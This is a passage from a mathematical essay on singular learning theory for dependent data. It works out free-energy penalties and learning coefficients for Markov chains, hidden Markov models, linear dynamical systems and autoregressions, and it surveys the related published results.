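So λ is half the parameter count and m = 1, as in a regular model with independent samples. The weather chain described earlier, which repeats the previous day's state with probability 0.9, has two free parameters if the model allows sun and rain different probabilities, so λ = 1. For a record of 1,000 transitions, half from each state, in which the weather repeats exactly 90 per cent of the time, F_n is 6.79 higher than the loss at the true probabilities. For 100,000 transitions in the same proportions, the excess is 11.39. The increase of 4.60 is close to λ log 100, which is 4.61.

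All 1,000 transitions count towards estimating the transition probabilities, despite the strong correlation between successive days, because whether the weather repeats is independent from one day to the next. The correlation would reduce the effective sample size for a modeller who wanted only the long-run share of rainy days. The correlation between days s apart is 0.8^s, which multiplies the variance of the estimated share by 9, so 1,000 days estimate it about as precisely as 111 independent days would.

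With a memory of r steps there are k^r rows, and the coefficient becomes k^r(k − 1)/2. For a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the size that Hoogland and colleagues used, a one-step chain has a λ of about 12.5 million. Their transformer had only 3.4 million parameters, because a network shares its parameters between contexts.

The coefficient of log N changes if some transition never occurs. Strelioff and colleagues point out that older methods, which assume a roughly normal likelihood, fail in this case, whereas the exact formula still applies. Suppose that sun always follows rain. After N rainy days, the factor for the rain row is 1/(N + 1), and its negative logarithm grows as log N, twice the usual ½ log N. This happens because the true probability lies at the edge of its range, where the loss rises linearly and good parameters are scarcer than around an interior optimum. The log-likelihood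 ratio is not analytic at a probability of zero, so this case falls outside Watanabe's assumptions and does not contradict the ceiling of d/2. A Dirichlet prior with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) puts more weight near the edge and restores the usual ½ log N.

### A singular chain

Now let the symbols be +1 and −1, and let two parameters a and b, each between −½ and ½ with a uniform prior, determine the transitions:

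p(x_t | x_{t−1}) = (1 + 2ab x_{t−1}x_t)/2

The product y_t = x_{t−1}x_t is +1 when the symbol repeats and −1 when it changes. The chance of a repeat is ½ + ab whatever the current symbol is, so the products are independent. Given x₀, the sequence and the products determine each other, so both have the same free energy. The products are equivalent to independent tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + ab, so the ordinary theorem applies.

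When the true ab is 0, λ = ½ and m = 2, as for that coin. At n = 1,000 the penalty is ½ log 1,000 − log log 1,000, or about 1.5. Multiplying half the parameter count by log 1,000 would give 6.9. Both figures leave out the bounded term, which is small for this model. If exactly half of the products are +1, integrating over the prior gives a penalty of 1.3. For the same data, a chain with two free transition probabilities would have a penalty of 5.8 if half the transitions started from each symbol.

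The symbols in this example are independent coin tosses at ab = 0, but the same result can hold when they are dependent. If the chance of a repeat is changed to ¾ + ab, with a and b small enough to keep it below 1, neighbouring symbols have a correlation of ½ at ab = 0. The products of neighbouring symbols are still independent and the excess loss is still comparable to a²b², so λ = ½ and m = 2 as before.

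The trick requires a repeat to be equally likely after +1 and after −1. Otherwise, the distribution of y_t depends on x_{t−1}, and the products are no longer independent.

### A proof for finite chains

A general chain first needs a population loss. Suppose that the model can reproduce the true matrix M₀, and write M_w for the matrix at parameter w. The error in state i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next symbol:

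D_i(w) = Σ_j M₀(j | i) log( M₀(j | i) / M_w(j | i) )

If every state can reach every other, the chain has a single stationary distribution π, and π_i is the long-run share of time in state i. The population excess loss is K(w) = Σ_i π_i D_i(w), the average of the excess loss D_i(w) in each state, weighted by π_i. The volume of parameters with small K defines λ and m as it does for independent samples.

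The empirical excess loss is an average of the terms

f_t(w) = log p(x_t | x_{t−1}, w₀) − log p(x_t | x_{t−1}, w)

Given everything up to time t − 1, the next symbol has distribution M₀(· | x_{t−1}), so the expected value of f_t(w) is the divergence D_i(w) for the current state i = x_{t−1}. Subtracting this divergence from f_t(w) leaves a martingale difference. Subtracting the stationary average K(w) instead would not, because the remainder has a positive expected value after any state whose divergence exceeds K(w).

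One can subtract the conditional mean whether or not the model is realizable. If the model is realizable, this mean is never negative and is zero in every state at an optimal parameter. If the model can't reproduce the true chain, the best parameter may do better than a nearby one in some states and worse in others. The random fraction of time the chain spends in each state then adds further fluctuations.

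For a finite realizable chain, these facts lead to the free energy formula by a short argument. Assume that the parameter set is compact, that the transition probabilities are analytic in w, and that they are all at least some δ > 0. Splitting each f_t into its conditional mean and the martingale difference gives

n K_n(w) = Σ_i N_i D_i(w) + R_n(w)

The share of time N_i/n converges to π_i, so with probability approaching 1 the first sum lies between nK(w)/2 and 2nK(w). These bounds hold for all w simultaneously because the counts N_i do not depend on w.

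The remainder R_n(w) is the sum, over pairs of states (i, j), of (N_ij − N_i M₀(j | i)) × log(M₀(j | i)/M_w(j | i)). The first factor is a sum of n uncorrelated terms, each with variance at most ¼, so it is of order √n. The second is at most a constant times √K(w), because a divergence between distributions bounded away from zero is at least a constant times the squared log-ratio. Therefore |R_n(w)| ≤ Z_n √(nK(w)) for some random Z_n that is bounded in probability and does not depend on w.

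Since Z√(nK) is at most nK/4 + Z², the exponent n K_n(w) lies between nK(w)/4 − Z_n² and 3nK(w) + Z_n². For any positive constant c, the integral of exp(−cnK(w)) over the prior is of order (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, and c affects only the constant factor. The free energy integral lies between two such integrals, up to a bounded random factor, so Watanabe's formula for F_n holds, with λ and m taken from this K.

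The argument requires no symmetry, and rows may share parameters in any analytic way. It does not use a Gaussian limit, although finding the distribution of the bounded term would require one.

This argument relies on having finitely many states. The randomness in K_n comes from k² counts, so convergence of those counts gives convergence at all parameters together. Also, D_i(w) can't exceed K(w)/π_i. With continuous symbols, or a model that conditions on an unlimited past, neither fact is available. A proof like Watanabe's would then need new arguments, valid for dependent data, to show that K_n converges uniformly and that ξ_n converges as a random function. It would also need a conditional form of relatively finite variance. Given the past, the mean of f_t(w)² must be at most a constant times the mean of f_t(w). Finally, the average of these conditional means of f_t(w) must differ from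 K(w) by an amount that is small compared with K(w) near the optimum.

### Published results for dependent data

No published theorem appears to give the λ log n term for singular models on one long path of a general ergodic or mixing process, though some results cover parts of the problem.

Sandrić and Šebek (2021), in *Learning from Non-Irreducible Markov Chains*, prove a version of uniform convergence for chains that may be unable to reach every region of the state space. One example halves the current value and then adds 0 or ½ with equal probability, so a chain that starts at a rational number never reaches an irrational one. Their theorem instead requires that two copies of the chain started at different points move closer together on average, at a fixed rate. The empirical loss then converges to the stationary loss uniformly over a class of predictors, with an exponentially small chance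 of a large deviation. The theorem does not cover the fluctuations near the optimum or the Bayesian evidence.

Other work assumes mixing, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent. The α-mixing coefficient at distance s is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)|, where A concerns the past and B concerns times at least s steps later. In *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*, Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016) derive error rates for several kinds of mixing. For methods that minimise the empirical loss, the rates match those for independent data once n is replaced by an effective number of observations. They also cite an earlier proof that no learning method is consistent for every stationary ergodic source, so consistency results this general need some condition stronger than ergodicity. Their theorems concern the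 error of a chosen predictor and do not cover free energy.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest extension of Watanabe's theorem. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and its regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. Each sample is a whole episode of bounded length, and its states follow one another as in a Markov chain. Different episodes may come from different versions of the agent. Elliott and colleagues therefore reweight each episode by how much more or less likely the candidate policy is to produce it than the version that did. Every term in the empirical regret then has the same expected value, so there is a single population loss. Lyapunov's central limit theorem, which allows terms with different distributions, replaces the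 usual one.

The theorem gives a free energy of n G_n(w₀) + λ log n, up to an error smaller than log n, where G_n is the reweighted empirical regret. It holds near global optima if no possible episode has a return above the optimal expected return from its starting state, as in deterministic environments whose optimal policy the model contains. At other local minima, it requires a relative version of the finite variance condition. Here n is the number of independent episodes, as it was the number of independent text windows before. The theorem does not apply to one long path, because that would be a single episode.

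*On WAIC for Dependent Data* (Kadhem, 2026) modifies WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for estimating prediction error from the training data. WAIC's complexity penalty is the sum of the posterior variances of the individual log-likelihood terms. Kadhem instead uses the posterior variance of their sum, which includes the covariances between terms, and assumes that dependence decays exponentially. The main theorem shows that the modified criterion, per observation, is within order 1/√n of the expected loss. This bound is too coarse to detect a complexity effect of order λ/n, and the proof relies on an expansion around the posterior mode that is not valid in general for singular models.

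Kadhem also states that the new criterion reduces exactly to WAIC for independent data, but a simple case contradicts this. For independent normal observations with unit variance, an unknown mean and a flat prior, the posterior variances of the individual log-likelihood terms add up to about 1, while the posterior variance of their sum is ½. The two differ because the terms depend on the same uncertain mean, so their posterior covariances are not zero.

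*An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) gives an expansion with a singular coefficient and a log log term. Its "general Markov models" are distributions over variables arranged on a tree, and the sample consists of independent draws of those variables, so the expansion does not cover one long sequence from a Markov chain.

### Absorbing states and slow mixing

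The finite-chain proof assumed that every transition has positive probability. That assumption fails for a machine that breaks with unknown probability q each day and is never repaired. If it breaks on day 10, a modeller with a uniform prior on q gives the record probability 1/110, so the free energy is 4.70. Observing the broken machine for a million more days would change neither the free energy nor the posterior for q, which has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

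The stationary distribution puts all its weight on the broken state, where q has no effect. K(w) is therefore zero for every q, and λ is 0. This is the correct coefficient for the free energy, which stays bounded, but it does not measure how well the data determine the parameters. Extra days of data after the machine breaks would not help predict the life of a second machine.

With two absorbing groups of states, even the coefficient λ becomes random. Suppose the first step enters a group of two states or a group of three with equal probability, and the chain then stays in that group forever. If the model has this structure built in and the transition probabilities within each group are free, λ is 1 on half of the paths and 3 on the other half, so no single value describes the source.

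When a chain mixes slowly, the formula is correct in the limit but can be inaccurate until n is very large. For example, a source might have two topics, each with its own two symbols. Within each topic, the symbols alternate with an unknown probability, which can differ between topics. The topic changes with a known probability of one in a million per step. The two unknown probabilities give λ = 1, so for a sequence of 1,000 steps the formula gives a penalty of log n, or 6.9. But such a sequence has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a topic change, so the penalty is usually close to ½ log n, or 3.5. The second unknown probability adds its own ½ log n only when n is well beyond a million.

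### Predicting the next symbol

Slow mixing has a larger effect on prediction. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, study a forecaster who sees one path of a stationary chain and then gives probabilities for the next symbol. The minimax risk is the lowest expected divergence from the true probabilities that any method can guarantee across all such chains. The rates below also include the long-known rate for independent draws.

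| Source with k symbols | Minimax risk after n symbols |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | (k − 1)/(2n), to leading order |
| Markov chain, k = 2 | of order (log log n)/n |
| Markov chain, k from 3 up to order √n | of order (k²/n) log(n/k²) |
| Reversible Markov chain, fixed k, spectral gap above a fixed positive number | of order 1/n |

The spectral gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of M other than 1. A small gap means the chain's current state affects its later states for many steps. The weather chain has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, so its gap is 0.2.

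A chain with three states shows where the extra logarithm comes from. From state 1, the chain moves to state 2 or state 3 with probability 1/n each, and otherwise stays. It moves between states 2 and 3 with an unknown probability p, and returns from either to state 1 with probability 1/n. On about 15 per cent of paths, the chain starts in state 1, later leaves, and does not return. Only the transitions after it leaves give information about p. The time of departure is roughly uniform, so the number s of these useful transitions is also roughly uniform, between almost 0 and almost n. The error in estimating p is of order 1/s, and the average of 1/s over these values is about (log n)/n. At n = 1,000 this average is 0.0075, compared with 0.001 if all the transitions were useful.

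A two-state chain cannot have such a waiting state. It is difficult to predict when it has changed state only once, because the forecaster has never seen it leave its current state. *On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) proves a lower bound by letting the probability of leaving be 1/log n, 1/(log n)² and so on, down to about 1/√n. Not knowing the order of magnitude of this probability increases the error by a factor of log log n. The paper also gives an upper bound of order k²(log log n)/n for every k, but the three-state chain contradicts it. Han and colleagues trace the conflict to implicit assumptions about mixing in the earlier proof.

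These rates are consistent with an error of λ/n for a fixed chain, because the minimax risk allows the worst chain to change with n. The three-state example has a spectral gap of about 3/n, so it mixes more slowly as the sample grows. For a fixed chain with a positive gap, n eventually exceeds the mixing time by any factor. For chains whose transition probabilities all exceed a fixed δ, Hao and colleagues find that the minimax risk is k(k − 1)/(2n) to leading order, which is λ/n, when each row's error is weighted by the stationary probability of its state. If instead the forecaster must estimate every row well and transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error is log k at every n, because the path may never visit some state.

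Free energy is much less sensitive to mixing than the error at a single step. Han and colleagues bound the excess loss of the uniform-prior model over the true chain by

k(k − 1) [log(1 + n/(k(k − 1))) + 1]

on every possible path, for every chain, including absorbing ones. The coefficient is twice k(k − 1)/2 because the bound also covers forbidden transitions, each of which costs log n instead of ½ log n. *Minimax redundancy for Markov chains with large state space* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for reversible chains. To bring the excess per symbol below a fixed level takes a number of samples proportional to k², however slowly the chain mixes.

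The excess in free energy is the sum of the prediction errors at all earlier steps. For any one chain, this total is at most of order log n, although adding up the worst-case errors, which are of order (log t)/t, would give a total of order (log n)². The two totals differ because no single chain is the worst at every sample size. For example, a chain that leaves its waiting state with probability 2/1,000 per step is hard to predict after about 1,000 steps, but after a million steps it has visited all three states many times.

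## Hidden Markov models learned from many sequences or from one

In a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain moves between k hidden states, and at each step the current state produces a visible symbol at random. Suppose the hidden chain is the weather chain described earlier, and someone in a windowless office records only whether a colleague arrives with an umbrella. The colleague carries one on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of sunny days. Records s days apart then have a correlation of 0.36 × 0.8^s.

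The umbrella records are not a Markov chain. Yesterday's umbrella is imperfect evidence about yesterday's weather, so the umbrellas of earlier days still help predict today's umbrella, and the best forecast depends on the whole past. The proof for finite chains doesn't apply, because in that proof the only randomness came from the counts of k² visible transitions. The likelihood is also more complicated, because it sums over every possible hidden path. With two states and 1,000 days there are 2^1000 paths, but a recursion that updates the probability of each state day by day computes the sum in about k² operations per day.

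### A surplus hidden state

Suppose the data are independent tosses of a fair coin and the model has two hidden states. The chain moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability p and back with probability q, and it starts from its stationary distribution. Heads has probability g₁ in state 1 and g₂ in state 2.

This model can reproduce the fair coin in several ways. If g₁ = g₂ = ½, then p and q have no effect. If p = 0 and g₁ = ½, the chain is always in state 1, so q and g₂ have no effect. Exchanging the two states gives a third set of parameter values. These sets cross one another, and the model is singular.

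Suppose that the data are many independent sequences of some fixed length, at least two tosses each. Let v = p/(p + q) be the long-run share of time in state 2, r = 1 − p − q the strength of the chain's memory, δ = g₁ − g₂ the gap between the states, and a the amount by which the overall chance of heads differs from ½. Two tosses s steps apart have covariance v(1 − v)δ²r^s, and the higher-order dependence among three or more tosses also contains the factor v(1 − v)δ²r. If g₁ and g₂ stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the excess population loss is therefore comparable to

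a² + v²(1 − v)²δ⁴r²

With a uniform prior, Watanabe's rules for sums and products now give λ. The term a² contributes ½. The product contributes ¼, the smallest of the coefficients of its factors v² (½), r² (½) and δ⁴ (¼). Therefore λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾, and m = 1.

For 10,000 sequences, the penalty is 6.9, compared with 18.4 for a regular model with four parameters and 4.6 for a one-state model. The surplus state adds little to the penalty because the loss rises only as the fourth power of the gap δ. With 10,000 sequences, one can barely distinguish a fair coin from a pair of states whose chances of heads are 0.45 and 0.55.

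### Free energy from many sequences

Yamazaki and Watanabe (2003), in *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models*, applied the algebraic method to these models and derived the asymptotic order of their free energy, which they call stochastic complexity. A theorem of this kind in *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) bounds the free energy, measured relative to the true distribution, by C + μ log n for every n. It assumes that the model contains the true distribution, possibly with fewer hidden states, and that the prior is positive at the true parameters.

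A bound of this form for hidden Markov models takes only a few steps. Suppose that the source has k₀ states, the model has k, and each state has b emission parameters. Let the model use k₀ of its states to copy the source and almost never enter the others. The k₀ states in use have k − 1 free transition probabilities and b emission parameters each, and all of these must lie within order 1/√n of their targets. The parameters of the unused states can take any values. If every symbol has positive probability in every state and the prior is positive at these parameters, then

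λ ≤ k₀(k − 1 + b)/2

For a ten-state model of a three-state source with b = 1, this gives an upper bound of 15, whereas half the parameter count is 50. The bound isn't always tight. For the fair coin it is 1, but the exact value is ¾, because making the two states alike gives a smaller value than emptying one of them.

Yamazaki (2009), in *On the likelihood function of HMMs for a long data sequence*, distinguishes two formats of training data: a large set of sequences and one very long sequence. He writes that algebraic geometry determines how well the model generalises in the first format, but that no theoretical analysis existed for the second. By this distinction, the 2003 result belongs to the first format, so n must count sequences there. Each sequence is one sample, like each context in Chen and Murfet's analysis.

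The sequences must be long enough to determine the parameters. Yamazaki (2010), in *代理ベイズ学習に基づくHMMのためのデータ系列長*, derives a length that hidden Markov models need for complete parameter learning. The coin example shows why length matters. Sequences of one toss determine only the overall chance of heads, so λ is ½ and the surplus state doesn't increase it. Pairs also determine the covariance, and longer sequences add only multiples of the same two quantities, so λ is ¾ at every length from two upwards. For the umbrella source, each sequence must cover at least three days. Pairs of days determine only the overall rate and the correlation between neighbours, and these two numbers can't fix four parameters. Triples determine four numbers, which fix the parameters up to the labels of the states.

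The free energy integral is hard to compute, so many users replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, a method called variational Bayes. The variational free energy is an upper bound on the true free energy. Hosino, Watanabe and Watanabe (2005) derived the asymptotic form of this bound for models with surplus states in *Stochastic complexity of variational Bayesian hidden Markov models*. Under some priors, the bound is much smaller than in models whose parameters the data can identify.

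Linear dynamical systems are the continuous counterpart of hidden Markov models. A hidden vector evolves by a linear rule with noise, and the observations are linear functions of it with further noise. Naito and Yamazaki (2014), in *Asymptotic Marginal Likelihood on Linear Dynamical Systems*, analysed the singularities of these models and obtained asymptotic forms for the free energy and the prediction error in general dimensions. Earlier work had covered only models in which the hidden state and the observation are both one-dimensional.

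In the one-dimensional case, let the hidden state follow x_t = f x_{t−1} + noise and the observation be y_t = c x_t + noise, with both noises of variance 1 and |f| at most 0.9. Suppose the observations are pure noise, so that c = 0 is correct and f has no effect. A small c raises the variance of y by c²/(1 − f²) and gives observations s steps apart a covariance of c²f^s/(1 − f²). The excess loss is comparable to the square of these changes, c⁴, so λ is ¼, whereas half the parameter count is 1. If the variance of the observation noise is also unknown, λ is ¾, as for the coin. With several hidden dimensions, rotating the hidden coordinates leaves the observations unchanged, so even a system of the right size has a surface of equivalent parameters.

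By Watanabe's theorem, these coefficients appear in the free energy when n is the number of independent series of fixed length. A single long series, the usual case in engineering, would need a separate proof that the empirical loss converges.

### Latent trees

*An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* studies tree-structured models, where "Markov" refers to dependence along the branches of the tree. It also uses the first format, since its sample size N counts independent draws. Biologists use these models for evolutionary trees. The leaves are observed binary variables, such as whether each living species has a trait, and the inner nodes are hidden ancestors.

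In these theorems, the coefficient of log N depends on which leaves are correlated. A model with three leaves joined to one hidden node has seven parameters. If all three pairs of leaves are correlated, the coefficient is 7/2, half the parameter count. It falls to 5/2 if only one pair is correlated and to 2 if none are.

A two-state hidden Markov model with binary symbols and a fixed length is also a tree, with a row of hidden nodes and one leaf attached to each. But its transition and emission probabilities are the same at every step, whereas in the tree model each edge has its own parameters, so the tree theorems don't directly give the hidden Markov model's learning coefficient.

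### Experiments on one long sequence

From here on, n is the number of symbols in a single sequence. Yamazaki found experimentally that the likelihood function for this format implicitly contains what he calls a local maximum factor, which can slow learning, and he explained the factor by analysing the function. He also found that this slow learning goes with high performance when the model is evaluated in the stationary state. In a companion report, *On the Posterior Distribution of HMMs for a Long Sequence* (2009), he showed experimentally that the Bayesian posterior has an unusual shape and traced this to the same likelihood. These findings describe the course of learning and do not include a coefficient of log n.

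In *Structure estimation using time-dependent data in hidden Markov models*, Matsumoto and Watanabe (2009) defined a prediction error suited to dependent data, which they call the ergodic generalization error, and computed it in simulations. The error fell in inverse proportion to the number of training data, as it does for independent samples, but the coefficient depended strongly on the time dependence of the source.

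Such a dependence need not mean that the theory fails for a single path. Even with independent sequences, λ for the two-state model is ¾ if the source is a fair coin and 2 if its two states really differ, however slightly. In a finite sample the change is gradual, because a correlation of 0.01 between neighbouring symbols can be distinguished from sampling noise only after about 10,000 symbols. Until then, the source looks like a fair coin. Measured coefficients would therefore vary with the strength of the dependence even if λ were the same for one path as for many sequences.

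### The diverging likelihood ratio

Results from outside singular learning theory show where Watanabe's proof fails. In 2000, Gassiat and Keribin studied the test of one hidden state against two on a single path, which compares the highest likelihood each model can reach. When the source has one state, the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods would normally stay bounded in probability, but Gassiat and Keribin found it unbounded, as reported in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (Gassiat and Rousseau, 2012).

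A rough calculation for the fair coin shows how this can happen. For a small gap δ, the two-state model gains likelihood if nearby tosses tend to agree, and r determines how far apart those tosses can be. For each r, a statistic adds up the agreement between pairs of tosses, weighted by r^s at distance s. After scaling, it is close to a standard normal variable Z, and if Z is positive, the best δ increases the log-likelihood by about Z²/2.

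Statistics with very different memory lengths are nearly uncorrelated. For memories of 10 and 1,000 steps (r = 0.9 and r = 0.999), the correlation is about 0.19. Memory lengths can range from 1 to about n on a path of n tosses, so the number of nearly independent statistics grows as log n. The largest of them eventually exceeds any fixed value, and the log-likelihood gain grows roughly as log log n. This growth is slow, since log log n is only 2.6 at a million tosses.

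In Watanabe's proof, the exponent n r(u)² − √n r(u) ξ_n(u) can't fall below −ξ_n(u)²/4. If the log-likelihood ratio has no bound, the largest value of ξ_n has no bound either, and ξ_n can't converge to a well-behaved Gaussian process over the whole parameter space. The third use of the sampling assumption therefore fails because of dependence in the model, even though the source is a sequence of independent tosses. This problem does not arise with many sequences of a fixed length, because memories much longer than the sequences all look alike, so additional sequences do not add new statistics.

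Chen, Fuh and Kao (2024), in *Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood*, discuss another defect that is easy to confuse with the divergence Gassiat and Keribin found. If each state emits normally distributed readings with its own mean and variance, the likelihood grows without bound, at any sample size, when one state's mean equals a single reading and its variance shrinks towards zero. Bounding the variances away from zero removes this defect but not Gassiat and Keribin's divergence, which also occurs with well-behaved emissions.

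### Bounds on the free energy of one path

A diverging maximum does not by itself make the free energy fall far below n L_n(w₀), because the free energy depends on the likelihood averaged over the prior. At any fixed parameter, the ratio of the model's probability for the data to the true probability has an expected value of 1. Averaging over the prior leaves this expected value unchanged, so the averaged ratio exceeds 100 with probability at most 1 per cent. So with at least 99 per cent probability, F_n is no more than 4.6 below n L_n(w₀), whatever the dependence in the data.

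An upper bound for the coin comes from the region where p and q are between 0.1 and 0.9, |a| is at most n^(−1/2) and |δ| is at most n^(−1/4). This region has prior probability of order n^(−3/4). Within it, past tosses shift the hidden-state probabilities by order δ, which changes the forecast for the next toss by order δ². Every forecast is therefore within order n^(−1/2) of ½, which adds order 1/n per toss to the expected loss and a bounded amount over the whole path. Hence the expected free energy exceeds the expected loss at the truth by at most ¾ log n plus a constant.

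This matches the value of λ for many sequences, but a proof that ¾ is exact would also have to show that no other region adds more to the integral. The region in doubt is where the chain rarely switches. A memory of L steps requires p + q to be below about 1/L, which has a probability of order 1/L² under a uniform prior. This volume estimate suggests, but does not prove, that the region matters little.

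If the number of states is correct, the single-path theory is largely complete. Gassiat and Rousseau cite a theorem of de Gunst and Shcherbakova showing that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution of width 1/√n. The log n coefficient of the free energy is then k(k − 1 + b)/2, which is 2 for the umbrella source. Gerencsér and Molnár-Sáska, in *Adaptive Encoding and Prediction of Hidden Markov Processes*, study the corresponding coding problem and verify a condition of Jorma Rissanen's that leads to a lower bound on the mean performance of universal codes. Rissanen's lower bounds are half the parameter count times log n, except on a set of parameters with vanishing volume. Sources with fewer states than the model fall in that exceptional set, so a coefficient of ¾ does not contradict the bounds.

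### The posterior with too many states

Gassiat and Rousseau studied where the posterior concentrates given one observed sequence when the model has surplus states. Their first theorem multiplies the distance between the true and the model's distributions of a few consecutive symbols by a measure of how fast the hidden chain mixes. The posterior concentrates where this product is at most of order √((log n)/n), where n is the sequence length. For two states with switching probabilities p and q, the mixing measure is the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If p + q is about n^(−1/2), the theorem barely constrains the distance, so slowly switching chains could keep posterior weight even if they described the data badly.

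A prior can rule this out by making small transition probabilities unlikely. Gassiat and Rousseau consider Dirichlet priors on each row of the transition matrix and require the exponents α₁, …, α_k to sum to more than k(k − 1 + b). For two states with one emission parameter each, the sum must exceed 4, but the uniform prior has a sum of 2. With a sum of 8, the distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) log n. A prior that vanishes exponentially fast at zero gives n^(−1/2) (log n)^(3/2), almost the usual rate. Under either kind of prior, counting the distinct, non-empty states in the posterior gives a consistent estimate of the true number of states.

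They give a more exact result for a two-state model of a one-state source. The posterior gives both states a share of the time that does not vanish, and their emission parameters approach the true value at rate n^(−1/4). The theorem requires the prior exponents to exceed 3b/4, which the uniform prior satisfies when b = 1. It excludes coins, because a mixture of two coins is another coin, but it covers normal readings with an unknown mean. For these, λ with many sequences is again ¾, and a loss of order δ⁴ would produce the same n^(−1/4) rate.

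The rate does not determine λ for a single path, because it describes only how the posterior distributes its weight across parameters, not the normalising constant, which gives the free energy. A step in the proof does show that λ is at most half the parameter count, because parameters within order 1/√n of one correct parameter have prior probability of order n^(−k(k−1+b)/2) and nearly the same likelihood as that parameter.

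Chen and colleagues compute the marginal likelihood for each number of states up to some maximum and choose the number that makes it largest. This minimizes the free energy F_n, which is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. They prove that this choice is consistent when the data are a single sequence. Their main conditions are that the true transition probabilities are all positive, the emission parameters lie in a compact set and different mixtures of emissions are distinguishable. The proof covers normal emissions with unequal variances, to which existing consistency results for the Bayesian information criterion (whose penalty is half the parameter count times log n) do not apply.

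Consistency means that a model with surplus states eventually has the higher free energy, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap. For normally distributed readings from a one-state source, the argument used for the coin shows that the expected free energy gap between the two-state and one-state models is at most about ¼ log n plus a constant. At 10,000 readings the logarithmic part is 2.3, which corresponds to odds of ten to one. The method may therefore need a very long path to reject a surplus state with confidence.

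### Predicting the next symbol from one path

*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) extended the study of worst-case prediction error from visible Markov chains to hidden ones. When the numbers of states and symbols are fixed and at least two, the minimax risk is of order (log n)/n, compared with (log log n)/n for a visible two-state chain. The best earlier result for hidden chains was of order 1/log n and used a weaker measure of error.

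The method starts from a probability distribution Q over whole sequences that fits every hidden Markov model reasonably well. The forecaster uses Q to make n forecasts, from the last symbol alone, the last two, and so on up to the whole path, and averages them. The expected error is at most the total excess loss of Q divided by n, plus a memory term for the symbols that the shorter forecasts leave out.

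Both parts have simple bounds. The past can inform the future only through the current hidden state, which has k possible values, so the memory term is at most (log k)/n. For the excess loss, suppose that Q averages over uniform priors on all transition and emission rows and on the initial state. If the hidden path were visible, Q would lose at most log(n + 1) per free parameter, as for a visible chain. This holds for every hidden path, so it also holds for their sum. The free energy therefore exceeds the loss at any parameter by at most

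(k(k − 1) + k(ℓ − 1)) log(n + 1) + log k

on every possible sequence, whether or not the chain mixes. For two states and two symbols, the first term is 4 log(n + 1).

This confirms that the free energy excess on one path is at most of order log n, with no assumptions about mixing or identifiability. But the coefficient 4 is far above the ¾ that bounds the expected excess for a fair coin, because the bound has to hold for every source at once. The prediction theorem also doesn't give the coefficient for any one source, because it determines the risk only up to a constant factor and the worst source may change with n.

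The optimal forecaster's running time is a power of n whose exponent grows with k² + kℓ. Han, Jiang and Wu give a faster method with an error of order (log k)(log ℓ)/log n. They also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time method can bring the worst-case error to zero if the number of symbols grows as a power of n and the number of states is large enough.

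## Linear autoregressions with and without a stationary distribution

In a linear autoregression, each value is a multiple of the previous value plus fresh noise:

x_t = ρx_{t−1} + e_t

Economists use such models for prices, output and interest rates. Suppose that x₀ = 0, that the e_t are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and that ρ is the only unknown. If |ρ| is below 1, the distribution of x_t converges to a stationary distribution. If ρ = 1 (a unit root), the series is a random walk, whose variance grows without bound, and if ρ is above 1, the series is explosive. In all three cases the same rule generates the data at every step, so any nonstationarity comes from accumulated noise and not from a change in the rule.

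### One parameter, three penalties

The free energy of this model has an exact formula. Let S_n be the sum of the squared past values, x₀² + … + x_{n−1}², and let ρ̂ be the least-squares estimate of ρ. Completing the square gives

n L_n(ρ) = n L_n(ρ̂) + ½ S_n(ρ − ρ̂)²

With a normal prior on ρ, of mean 0 and variance τ², the free energy integral is Gaussian, and

F_n = n L_n(ρ̂) + ½ log(1 + τ²S_n) + ρ̂²S_n / (2(1 + τ²S_n))

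The last term is below ρ̂²/(2τ²), so it stays bounded. Replacing ρ̂ with the true ρ in the first term also changes the total by a bounded amount in all three cases. The penalty ½ log(1 + τ²S_n) grows at a rate that depends on how fast S_n increases.

When |ρ| < 1, the variance of x_t approaches 1/(1 − ρ²), so S_n grows in proportion to n. In a random walk, the variance of x_t is t and the mean of S_n is n(n − 1)/2. In the explosive case, each step multiplies the variance by about ρ², so S_n grows as ρ^(2n). The table uses n = 1,000, and its fourth column gives the exact penalty for τ = 1 when S_n equals its mean.

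| ρ | Leading term | Leading term at n = 1,000 | Penalty at the mean S_n | Expected excess loss of the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ½ log n | 3.5 | 3.6 | about 0.0005 |
| 1 | log n | 6.9 | 6.6 | about 0.001 |
| 1.05 | n log ρ | 48.8 | 51.1 | about 0.049 |

The penalty for a single parameter can therefore grow at three different rates. It is roughly minus the logarithm of the prior probability of an interval of width 1/√S_n around the true value. In all three cases, the loss is quadratic in ρ, with λ = ½, and the penalty is ½ log S_n. Stationarity justifies replacing log S_n with log n.

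The last column follows from the first-order growth of F_n, since the expected loss of the next forecast is the expected value of F_{n+1} − F_n. In the explosive case, more data never bring the excess loss below log 1.05, even though the posterior for ρ has a standard deviation of about 10⁻²² after 1,000 steps. The forecast multiplies the error in ρ̂ by the current value, which grows as fast as the error shrinks, so the product keeps a standard deviation of about √(ρ² − 1), or 0.32, however long the series is.

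### Where Watanabe's proof fails at a unit root

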